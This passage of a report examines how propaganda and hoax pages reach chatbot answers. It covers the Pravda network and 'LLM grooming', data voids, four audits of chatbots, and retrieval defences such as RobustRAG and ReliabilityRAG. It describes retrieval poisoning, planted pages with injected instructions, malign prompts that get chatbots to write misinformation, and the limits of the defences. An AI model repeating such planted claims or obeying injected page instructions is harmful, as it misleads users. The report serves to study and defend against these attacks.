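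*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) suggests that a publisher's identity can also outweigh the quality of an article. It tested seven image-reading models on pictures of news pages that gave the same facts, written either in a well-sourced style or with warning signs of unreliability. The news brand and the web domain could change a model's credibility rating more than the writing did. The author's name, claims of authority and the page format mostly had no significant effect. A forger can easily copy a brand name onto a false page, but a chatbot can get the domain from the search engine, so the forger would have to get a page on the real site or hope that a similar address passes for it.

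### Rocks, glue and hot dogs

Google's AI Overviews gave false answers in 2024 even though nobody had attacked the system. Soon after the feature launched in the United States, it told one user to eat at least one small rock a day and another to add glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in the blog post *AI Overviews* that the first answer came from a satirical article that a geological software firm had republished on its website. Few serious pages discussed eating rocks, so the summary relied on one of the only sites that did. Reid called this a "data void", a subject with little good material online. She attributed answers like the one about glue to jokes on discussion forums.

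According to Search Engine Roundtable, Reid also wrote that Google had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with AI Overviews. An answer can be false without violating Google's content policy, so this figure is not an error rate.

By 2026 people were deliberately exploiting data voids. Germain got the idea from Lily Ray, a consultant who studies search rankings, who told him such manipulation was already widespread. He cites a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product in a category, relied about 44% of the time on a list whose publisher had ranked itself first. He also found answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study posted online by the company behind it.

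As with the rocks question, only one page addressed Germain's invented contest. A second invention, about traffic police who were good with hula hoops, also worked. When the presenter at Scientific American searched for it during an interview with Germain, AI Overviews named a nonexistent officer in Portland.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the hot-dog title from Germain with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the AI tool still named him. He thinks this was mainly because other pages had repeated his claim, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. That would fit the laboratory results on repetition, but Germain was guessing, and his site may have ranked higher.

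Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew of the problem and were working on it. Gizmodo found that after his story appeared, AI Overviews began to answer that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating, and ChatGPT seemed to have dropped the false claim. Correcting one answer after worldwide publicity is much easier than finding the ones that nobody has reported. Gizmodo notes that Google had withdrawn some AI Overviews on liver health earlier, in January 2026, but only after the Guardian reported that they were inaccurate and could put people at risk.

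On 15 May 2026 Google changed its spam policies to say they cover AI-generated answers in its search results, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* (Ticong, 2026) reports Google's position that this only clarified rules it already enforced. If Google's automated systems or human reviewers catch a site trying to manipulate the answers, the site is likely to rank lower or disappear from the results. Many of the techniques the policies describe leave traces a program can look for, such as hidden text, bought links or thousands of near-identical pages. But Germain had published one ordinary article on his own website, and to catch it, somebody would have had to find out that there was no contest in South Dakota.

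## What audits of chatbots with real propaganda found

Germain got a false claim into ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews with only one page. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, publishes roughly ten thousand articles a day. Since early 2025, researchers have disagreed about how much of this material reaches chatbots' answers, and why.

### A network with few readers

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024. It found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers the sites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) collects much of what researchers know about them. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, launched a service alongside the report to protect language models from foreign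 influence operations, so it stood to gain from an alarming result.

The network copies its articles from Russian state media, government agencies and pro-Kremlin influencers, and republishes them in dozens of languages on sites that look independent of one another. About 40 of the sites are in Russian and aimed at particular Ukrainian cities and regions. About 70 others target Europe, about 30 cover other parts of the world, and the rest each cover a subject such as NATO or Donald Trump.

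Few people read the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, while the website of the Russian state broadcaster RT had about 14.4 million. The network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers each. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the network appeared to be built for language models. The nonprofit called the tactic LLM grooming, which means publishing material in bulk so that language models will learn or cite it.

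DFRLab considers that aim almost certain, but the evidence for it is indirect. The network launched in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, so chatbots were probably not its original target. Viginum found that the sites use search engine optimisation, which would attract human readers as well as chatbots. A contractor paid by the article would also have a reason to publish millions of articles that nobody reads. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, stated the aim most plainly when he told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has spread Dougan's stories, but TigerWeb belongs to a Crimean web developer, Yevgeny Shevchenko.

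### Four audits

To test whether chatbots repeat what the network publishes, researchers run audits in which they put a fixed set of questions to several chatbots and grade the answers. NewsGuard published the first large audit in March 2025. About seven weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reused some of its questions for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. The American public broadcaster NPR ran a test with NewsGuard in July 2026 and reported it in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

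The fourth audit, *GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026), is a report for the British think tank Demos. It tested models on claims made by a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. Both the EU and the United States have sanctioned the foundation.

| Audit | Claims and chatbots | How the questions were put | What counts as failure here | Failures |
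|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 claims spread by the Pravda network; ten chatbots | Neutral, leading and malign | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33.55% of 450 answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts in English; four chatbots | Five adapted from NewsGuard, eight of their own | Confirming the claim | 5% of 416 |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims, in English; six chatbots | Neutral and leading | Never challenging the claim | 7% of 180 |
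| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | 50 claims, in English, French and German; five models | Prompts based on the claims | Endorsing the claim, or treating it as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% of 3,000 |

NewsGuard supplied claims or questions for three of the four audits, so they are less independent of one another than they look. Its researchers pick claims from a catalogue of falsehoods already spreading online.

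### Why 33% and 5% can both be right

NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways. A neutral question asked whether the claim was true. A leading question assumed it was true, as in "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" (Ukraine's president did not ban Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine.) A malign prompt was designed to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

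An audit's failure rate depends heavily on its mix of prompts. If a chatbot repeats a false claim in reply to 5% of neutral questions, 25% of leading ones and 70% of malign prompts, an audit with equal numbers of each would report 33%, and one with only neutral questions would report 5%. In NewsGuard's audit, 150 of the 450 prompts were malign and 151 answers repeated a falsehood. The malign prompts alone could account for almost all the failures, though they probably don't, since six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise about Truth Social. Leading questions also produce errors on subjects other than propaganda. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), which took its questions from BBC articles, found that the most vulnerable model accepted false premises 64% of the time.

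Critics have objected that the leading and malign prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says this is deliberate, because some users want their assumptions confirmed and propagandists use chatbots to write false articles in bulk. Both uses are worth testing, but a propagandist who asks for a false article and gets one hasn't been deceived. An average that includes such requests is therefore a poor measure of how chatbots answer people who simply want accurate information.

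The wording of prompts can't explain the whole gap, because Alyukov and colleagues took five of their thirteen prompts from NewsGuard. They also graded more leniently, counting only answers that confirmed the claim as failures. NewsGuard would also fail an answer that repeated the claim but urged caution.

The failure rate in NPR's test depends on how partly correct answers are counted. Its journalists checked whether each answer opened by correcting the claim, whether it analysed the premise or the sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. They classed an answer that did all three as a debunk, one that did none as a complete failure, and anything in between as muddled. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the claims. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that the chatbots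 left the claim unchallenged in 12 of 180 answers. By subtraction, around 18% were muddled, so the failure rate is 7%, or about 25% if muddled answers count as failures.

Meta AI gave a muddled answer when researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim had appeared in a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't say until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that the caveat was better than none but that readers might have to scroll past a lot of disinformation to find it.

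Counting refusals as failures raises a similar problem, because "I don't have enough information" may be the most accurate answer a chatbot can give about an event that no reliable source has reported. In its June 2025 audit, NewsGuard (2025) reported a 40% "fail rate" by adding the answers that contained false information (28.49%) to those that neither repeated nor refuted the claim (11.51%). On that basis, its March audit would have a fail rate of 52%.

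The results also depend on when the test is run. NewsGuard tests claims while they are spreading, and notes that chatbots give better answers once journalists have published corrections. By the time Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, news coverage of the March report had probably put several of its examples online, along with refutations. The companies may also have fixed some answers.

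The 5% averages chatbots that performed quite differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers, which works out to 14 of the 21 failures. The other three chatbots together failed about 2% of the time. Repeating thirteen questions 32 times also shows more about how consistently chatbots answer those questions than about how they would handle other claims, and a different thirteen could have given a noticeably different rate.

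None of these percentages measures how often ordinary users encounter propaganda. Estimating that would require data on what people ask chatbots, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies should publish such data in aggregated form.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

Chatbots that sometimes repeat propaganda may still be more reliable than search engines. NPR entered the same 30 questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. It counted a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By Abu-Fadel's count, this happened on 18 of 120 pages, or 15%, about twice the chatbots' rate.

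The comparison is fairly generous to search engines, because one accurate link anywhere on the page was enough to pass, and a user might click a different link. But their average includes Yandex, and if Yandex accounted for 12 of the 18 failures, the other three engines would have failed at the same rate as the chatbots.

The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links. They debunked most of the claims but left more unchallenged than the links did. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to debunk the claim, and DuckDuckGo's results fell in between. NPR didn't design its test to explain why summaries did worse than chatbots. The two may use the same kind of model, so the difference perhaps comes from answer length or from how much searching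 and checking the system does first.

Google disputed the method, saying that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. The first objection somewhat weakens the case for counting muddled answers as failures, but it matters much less for the comparison with search, where NPR counted only answers that never challenged the claim. The questions in all four audits were rare and unlike normal use. Microsoft said that its answers were grounded in search results, and the questions that NPR reported to it no longer produce a summary.

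Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that a teacher whose students got three-quarters of such questions right with a search engine "would be ecstatic". He often starts with a chatbot on unfamiliar subjects, partly because it can find refutations in languages he can't read. In one case the only debunk was in Turkish. He also recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again after its first answer. He says this usually improves the answer, though a similar request had mixed results in experiments by Xu and colleagues.

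### Citing a source and believing it

Headlines about chatbots "citing" propaganda can refer to very different answers. A chatbot might repeat a false claim without naming a source, cite a Pravda article as proof of the claim, or link to the article while explaining that the claim is false. Even a link in an answer that corrects the claim could send readers to the site.

In NewsGuard's audit, 56 answers linked to Pravda stories containing false claims. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, and the 56 answers were about 16% of the 360 from the other eight. Some of those answers refuted the claims. One chatbot correctly reported that there was no evidence Trump had ordered the closure of an American base in Greece, but its sources included three Pravda articles claiming that he had.

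Alyukov and colleagues graded whether an answer linked to the Pravda network separately from whether it repeated the false claim. Of their 416 answers, 34 linked to the network, and only four of these used the links to support the false claim. Of the other 30, only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports". Copilot produced nearly all the links, but Gemini produced most of the false answers, so an audit that counted only links would have misidentified the chatbot most likely to mislead.

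The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, counted sources in a study published in October 2025. Russian state-attributed material appeared in 18% of responses to 300 queries in five languages. The share was just over 10% for neutral queries and almost a quarter for queries designed to elicit pro-Russian views. ISD's definition of this material included Russian state media as well as covert sites, and a chatbot has good reason to cite state media when someone asks about the Russian government's position. The 18% therefore can't be compared with NewsGuard's 33% or with the 5%. NPR also checked for state-controlled and state-aligned sites, and found that AI answers mostly cited them about as often as search engines listed them.

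The Demos audit has a category that the others lack, for answers that discussed the subject without telling the reader that the source was under sanctions. According to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 30.9% of the answers fell into this category, while 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way and 16.6% endorsed them or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. The failure rate is therefore 16.6%, or 47.5% if answers that omitted the sanctions also count as failures. In one answer, GPT-4.1 Mini cited the foundation as evidence for a story that processed human meat was going to Ukrainian army warehouses and shops.

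The Demos results may not carry over to the chatbots most people use. OpenAI replied that the audit had tested a retired model available only to developers. Mistral, the French company behind another of the five models, drew a similar distinction between its raw models and its finished product. The audit also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model Alyukov and colleagues had tested more than a year earlier. The Demos figure, published in the summer of 2026, therefore partly describes systems from 2025, whereas NPR tested the chatbots the public was using in July 2026.

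### Grooming or data voids

The strongest disagreement is about why chatbots cite the Pravda network. NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project attribute this to grooming, the deliberate seeding of the web with text for AI models to absorb, while Alyukov and colleagues attribute it to data voids, topics that few reliable pages cover. For example, Google's AI Overviews drew on a satirical article about eating rocks because there were few serious pages on the subject.

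Their main evidence against grooming is that the links to Pravda depended on the type of prompt. If grooming had worked, they argue, the links would have appeared across all kinds of question. Three of the thirteen prompts concerned well-known claims that major news outlets had refuted, and none of the 96 answers to them linked to Pravda. The five prompts taken from NewsGuard produced 14 links in 160 answers. The other five closely followed details found only in Pravda stories, such as names and places in tales about biological laboratories, and produced 20 links in 160 answers.

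Other studies suggest that the supply of good sources matters. Abu-Fadel describes a working paper by Wack and colleagues, which found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that chatbots relied heavily on fact-checking sites when they answered such questions. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which also get more ordinary news coverage, so fact-checking probably doesn't explain the whole 17-point gap.

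But the two explanations are compatible, because grooming is something people do, and it would presumably work best where the web has a data void. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), by a co-author of NewsGuard's audit, makes this connection and describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target particular voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whether or not Western media have covered the same story.

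That is a reasonable argument about what the operators intend, but it matters less for the person who receives the answer. A network that copies everything will fill many voids without looking for them, and a false page can be the best match for a question about a void that nobody has heard of. The evidence from the prompts fits indiscriminate grooming, with pages that surface only where they have no competition, about as well as it fits no grooming at all.

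Demos researchers think the Foundation to Battle Injustice deliberately made its pages look like those of a genuine human rights group, using many small technical features of the kind used in generative engine optimisation (GEO). GEO is the commercial practice of getting material cited by AI systems. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 companies that sell it, though the Demos researchers don't accuse these companies of working for hostile states. But the foundation invents its stories, so there may have been few other pages about them for a model to find. Separating the effect of this scarcity from that of the technical features would require comparing pages that differ only in those features.

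The dispute affects what people should do. Alyukov and colleagues want search engines to warn users about data voids and pass those warnings on to chatbots, along with more support for reliable reporting on neglected subjects. They also worry that exaggerating the Kremlin's power over AI helps the Kremlin, whose campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. If the network fills data voids, both camps should want more reliable pages on obscure subjects. Wack and his colleagues' exploratory analysis suggests that fact-checks can improve later models once they enter the training data. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, in which warnings barely helped, although a real fact-check may state the correction more directly than those warnings did.

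### Training or search

An audit of a chatbot's answers usually can't establish how a falsehood got into them. The four chatbots in the Harvard study ran in their ordinary web versions, and all six in NPR's study had internet access. A false answer could therefore have come from a page the chatbot had just read or from its training.

A link to Pravda is good evidence that the chatbot found the page by search, but it doesn't prove that the page caused the error. Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their own answers. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, whose work NPR describes, found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. NPR also found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Anthropic's Claude failed to debunk a claim than in those where it succeeded.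 Those sources may have misled Claude, or a lack of better sources may explain both the failures and the citations.

The absence of a link proves even less, because a model that learned a claim from Pravda pages in its training data could repeat it without citing anything. Counting links is therefore a poor way to look for this kind of grooming. Common Crawl contains Pravda articles, so chatbots could have learned from them, but that doesn't prove that any did.

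A chatbot may also have taken the falsehood from the question itself. One chatbot answered that Zelensky had banned Truth Social because of posts critical of him, and it cited three Pravda articles. It might have been following one of those articles, or inventing a plausible reason for something the user had presented as fact. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely to explain their results because several chatbots supported the same falsehoods. But that agreement is weak evidence when the question is leading, since each chatbot received the same false premise.

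The age of a claim can help show where a chatbot's false answer came from. The claims in NPR's test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Most would have been too recent to be in the training data of chatbots tested that July, so the false answers probably came from search or from the wording of the questions. False answers about older stories, such as the one about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, may well have come from training. Testers could learn more by asking the same neutral question with search switched on and off. A false answer that appeared only with search on would probably have come from the retrieved pages, while one that persisted with search off would probably have been learned in training or made up.

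If the falsehoods come through search, the developer can block the sites, as DFRLab points out. NewsGuard replies that the network keeps adding new domains, and that blocking all of them would still leave the Russian state media and influencers it copies.

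## Methods that weigh sources against one another

A blocklist stops a propaganda site only until its operators register a new domain. A program that worked out which sites to trust by comparing what they publish could assess a new domain after processing enough of its pages. Researchers have been building such programs for well over a decade. The sceptical argument about text applies to all of them, because each relies on an assumption about where its text comes from, but a forger can break some of these assumptions much more easily than others.

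### Scoring sites by their claims

Truth discovery means estimating which claims are true and which sources are reliable at the same time. The reasoning is circular, since a site is reliable if its claims are true, and a claim is probably true if reliable sites make it. A program can start with a guess and go round the circle until the numbers settle:

1. Give every site the same trust.
2. Score each answer by adding up the trust of the sites that give it, as a share of the total for that question.
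3. Set each site's trust to the average score of its answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores stop changing.

Suppose five websites answer three questions about the bridge: how long it is, who designed it and when it opened. Sites A and B are right every time. The town hall runs C, D and E, which all give the same false answer to each question. In the first round every site counts equally, so each false answer scores 3/5, or 60%. The program then sets each site's trust to the score of its answers, which is 0.4 for A and B and 0.6 for the other three. With those weights, each false answer scores 1.8/2.6, or 69%, in the second round and 98% by the tenth, although the program has received no new evidence.

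Suppose somebody measures the bridge and reads the designer's name off a plaque. The program can then fix the scores for those two questions at 1 for the true answer and 0 for the false one, and run the loop again. The table shows how the lie about the opening year scores after this rerun.

| What C, D and E publish | Answers fixed from outside | Round 1 | Round 2 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
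| Three lies | None | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| Three lies | Length and designer | 60% | 27% | 0% |
| One lie, about the year | Length and designer | 60% | 62% | 62% |

If two answers are fixed, A and B win the third question even though they are outnumbered. But if the town hall tells the truth about the length and the designer, all five sites look equally good on everything the program can check, and the majority decides the year. The town hall would probably do this anyway, since it has no reason to lie about the length.

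A program that recognised C, D and E as one source would count two votes for the true answer and one against. Sites that share an unusual mistake have probably copied it, whereas honest sites will share correct answers without copying. In the last row of the table, the only mistake the three sites share is the one the program is trying to find, so the program can't use it as evidence of copying without already knowing that it is a mistake.

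Without fixed answers, the loop also lowers the trust assigned to any honest site that disagrees with most others, including the first to publish a correction.

### Google's attempt to score the web

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied a more elaborate version of this loop to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). Sixteen programs extracted 2.8 billion facts from more than two billion pages, recording each fact as a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". By default, the system started by assuming each site was right 80% of the time, then adjusted the figure round by round.

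The extraction programs made more mistakes than the websites did. In one illustration, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan, but five extractors of varying quality produce twelve reports of each answer from those pages. The system therefore estimated the extractors' reliability separately from that of the websites, so that a site would not lose trust because a program had misread it.

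The underlying model multiplies odds instead of adding up trust. If a site is right with probability A, and its errors fall evenly on n possible wrong answers, then each site that supports an answer multiplies the odds of that answer against any rival by

nA / (1 − A)

With A at 0.8 and ten possible wrong answers, the factor is 40. This makes sense if sites err independently, because two of them would seldom give the same wrong answer by chance, but copied pages always share their errors. In the five-website example, the lie would start with odds of 40 to 1 instead of 3 to 2. Dong and colleagues assumed independence and acknowledged that detecting copies among billions of sources was an unsolved problem.

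Outside knowledge helped here too. When the researchers used Freebase, a public database of facts, to set the starting scores, a measure of how well the system ranked true facts above false ones rose from 0.439 to 0.693, where 1 is perfect. Freebase also supplied much of the answer key, so the higher figure may be inflated.

The method gave high scores to good sources that few people knew. The researchers checked 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. PageRank is Google's measure of how well linked a page is. Of 15 celebrity gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

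However, the system found the five facts it needed for a reliable score on only about 119 million pages, roughly 6% of the total. It also gave credit for trivial facts. A site about Hindi films could earn trust largely by stating that each film's language was Hindi, and 12 of the 100 hand-checked sites had too few non-trivial facts. A forger could use trivial facts in the same way to build up a good score before publishing an important falsehood.

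### One page, one vote

A chatbot that has just run a search has perhaps ten pages to compare, too few to establish any site's record of accuracy. It can still limit the damage any one page does. In ordinary retrieval, the model reads all the pages together, so a single false page can affect the whole answer. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present RobustRAG, a system that has the model answer from each page separately and then combines the answers.

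When the answers are multiple-choice, the combination is a simple vote. An attacker who changes one page can take a vote from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. An answer that leads by m votes therefore survives any change to k pages as long as

m > 2k

If nine pages give the date as 1932 and one gives 1923, then 1932 leads by eight votes. If an attacker changes three of the nine pages, 1932 still wins 6 to 4, but changing a fourth would produce a tie. This is true whatever the false pages contain and however much the attacker knows about the system.

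Xiang and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who adds pages, which push the lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten. They count the votes of the original pages that remain and require the leading answer to be ahead by more votes than the number of pages added. In the example, adding three pages would leave a vote of at least 6 to 1 among the original pages, so 1932 would still win.

Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, drops those that appear in too few answers, and asks the model to reply using only the remaining keywords. With the published settings and ten answers, a keyword must appear in at least two, so a word found only in the answer from one false page is dropped. Another version builds the reply token by token,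 adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token after reading each page. One page can add at most 1 to any token's total.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with two 7-billion-parameter models, giving them ten Google results per question, one of which an attacker could control. They could guarantee a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions, whatever that page contained. For questions with short written answers, they could guarantee only 26–38%, although the models answered 53–71% correctly when nobody attacked. The researchers also ran real attacks, which succeeded in up to 100% of cases against ordinary retrieval and at most 15% against RobustRAG. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer.

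RobustRAG's guarantee holds only when useful honest pages outnumber false ones, so it fails if five of the ten pages are false. On an obscure subject, one false page may be enough to defeat the method, because RobustRAG doesn't count a page when the model finds nothing relevant in it and replies "I don't know". A search for the BBC journalist's invented hot-dog contest would have produced one answer and perhaps nine abstentions. RobustRAG keeps a keyword that appears in at least a fifth of the answers, or in three answers if that is fewer, so every keyword in a single answer would pass.

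The arithmetic also favors the leading answer when that answer is false. If the town hall's pages take nine of the ten places, a single accurate page cannot change the result, however good its evidence. Reading pages separately also fails on questions that require combining two pages. If one page says that the bridge opened in the year the ferry closed, and another says that the ferry closed in 1932, neither gives the opening year by itself. Xiang and colleagues left such questions for later work.

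### Dropping the pages that disagree

RobustRAG loses detail because it reduces pages to keywords or next-token probabilities. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses each page's separate answer only to decide which pages to keep. A second program compares every pair of answers and marks any contradictions. The system then finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, and the model reads those pages in full. If two groups are the same size, the system keeps the one with higher-ranked pages. For example, if the first and third results say 1932 and the second and fourth say 1923, it keeps the first and third.

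The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. One of the ten pages, either the top or the bottom result, contained instructions meant to make the model give a particular wrong answer. The question columns give the percentage answered correctly, and the biography columns give a quality score out of 100 assigned by another model.

| Method | Questions, no attack | Top page | Bottom page | Biographies, no attack | Top page | Bottom page |
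|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no performance when there was no attack, and it was far better than RobustRAG at writing biographies, which need more than a few keywords. Shen and colleagues report a similar pattern for pages that simply state falsehoods.

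They also prove that the system will very probably exclude every false page if there are many pages, at most a fifth of them are false, and the program that looks for contradictions is accurate enough. With eight honest pages, the program's rate of wrongly reporting a contradiction between two honest answers must be below one in sixteen. The program they used was right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, so the conditions may not hold in practice, and the experiments are probably a better guide than the proof.

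The two teams disagree about search rank. Shen and colleagues treat it as evidence of reliability, because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to manipulate it. Xiang and colleagues refuse to rely on it, because attackers can influence it. Rank is probably informative on a popular subject, where a new site has to overtake established ones. But on a subject that hardly anyone has written about, a forger's page can rank first because it is the only one.

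For longer lists of results, Shen and colleagues have the model answer from small random samples of pages, with higher-ranked pages more likely to be drawn. They report decent accuracy even when 40% of 50 pages were false. But the false pages were all at the bottom of the list, and with the published weights the bottom 20 pages account for less than 4% of the draws. If an attacker placed 20 pages at the top instead, those pages would account for nearly 90% of the draws.

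Newer methods still assume that most passages are honest. *PRA-RAG* (2026) represents combinations of passages as points in space and looks for the centre of a region that covers most of them. It reports that an attack with planted passages succeeded as little as 1% of the time. *RAGSentinel* (2026) estimates the direction in which the honest majority lies, using the geometric median, an average that a few extreme points cannot shift far.

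All of these methods can discount a good source because most others disagree with it. ReliabilityRAG removes pages that contradict the largest group of agreeing pages before the model writes its answer, so the answer can't mention the disagreement.

### Trust scores from outside

A system that has prior information about which sources are reliable does not have to follow the majority. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested one of the simplest ways to use such information, which is to multiply each page's similarity to the query by a fixed trust value for its type of source. Peer-reviewed research got 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50 and AI-generated text 0.30. A government page with a similarity of 0.5 would therefore score 0.45 and rank above a blog post with a similarity of 0.8,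 which would score 0.40.

The test ran ten queries on 120 health documents, ten of which were false and planted to match the queries. The share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. The share of planted documents fell only from 32% to 28%, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 places. Four queries returned fewer planted documents than before, four returned the same number and two returned more. The five results for each query came from fifteen candidates, so planted documents presumably got through when few of the trusted candidates matched the query well. With so few queries, a change of two places could easily be due to chance.

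Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon set the trust values by hand, and the planted documents were accurately labeled as AI-generated or written by users. When the researchers gave planted documents the labels of more trusted sources, the method kept them out less reliably. In the bridge example, the town hall's false page would get a trust value of 0.90 even with an accurate label, because the town hall is a government source, while an amateur historian who had posted a photograph of the 1932 opening would get 0.50.

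Trust values can also apply to individual statements. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) breaks documents into short facts, much as Google's system did, and has a language model rate each fact's credibility from 0 to 10. It ranks the facts by credibility and relevance, with 60% of the weight on credibility, then links the best ones into chains. This is meant for questions that take several steps to answer, which voting over separate pages handles badly.

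The researchers added one false document, written by a language model, to the sources for each question. They tested the system with ideal scores, 10 for Wikipedia documents and 1 for false ones, and then with scores generated by a model. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3 8B's answers that exactly matched the correct answer on three standard question sets. The "simple filter" discards documents that score below a threshold and shows the model the scores of the rest.

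| Method | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, no false document | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary retrieval, one false document | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| ReliableRAG, ideal scores | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |
| ReliableRAG, model-generated scores | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| Simple filter, model-generated scores | 38.6 | 23.4 | 15.3 |

With ideal scores, one false document did not visibly harm the system's performance. But assigning ideal scores requires already knowing which document is false, so this result is an upper bound on how well the system would do in practice. With model-generated scores, the system did 10 to 16 percentage points worse, and on HotPotQA it beat the simple filter by less than two points.

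The scoring model was fairly good at telling false documents from Wikipedia documents, with an AUC of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. For individual facts, which the method is meant to score, the AUC was only 0.67. Part of that drop may come from the grading, because false documents also contain true statements, and the test treated those as facts that should score low. In a reduced version of the system, replacing the default scorer with a stronger model of 35 billion parameters raised accuracy on HotPotQA from 34.4% to 41.3%.

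The scoring model is instructed to judge each fact against what it learned in training. It can reject the claim that Einstein won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, because the prize comes up many times in its training data. That data probably contains nothing about the bridge, and the model may give a true report of last week's events a low score because the report contradicts what it learned. It would also give a low score to a minority source that is right about something the model has wrong. The test questions came from Wikipedia, which training data covers well, so the results may overstate how well the method would work on obscure or recent subjects.

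### Teaching a model to use labels

A developer can also train the model to use a trust label shown beside each document, instead of adjusting the ranking. Jiang and colleagues tested one such model, a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned in 2024 on documents marked with their credibility. Even with ideal labels, it matched the correct answer exactly on only 5.8% of HotPotQA questions, and it scored 21.5% on a measure that gives credit for overlapping words. The model tended to write long explanations where the test called for a few words, so the exact-match score is little evidence of whether it had learned to use the labels.

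Such training teaches a model to respond to labels that somebody else supplies. If those labels are wrong, the model would presumably give false pages more influence and accurate ones less.

Developers could also label the text a model learns from, for example by putting each page's web address at the top. The model could then learn to produce 1923 under the town hall's address and 1932 under the others. A developer could prompt it to answer as a page from a trusted address would. If no trusted site has covered a bridge, the model's answer would be a guess at what such a site would publish.

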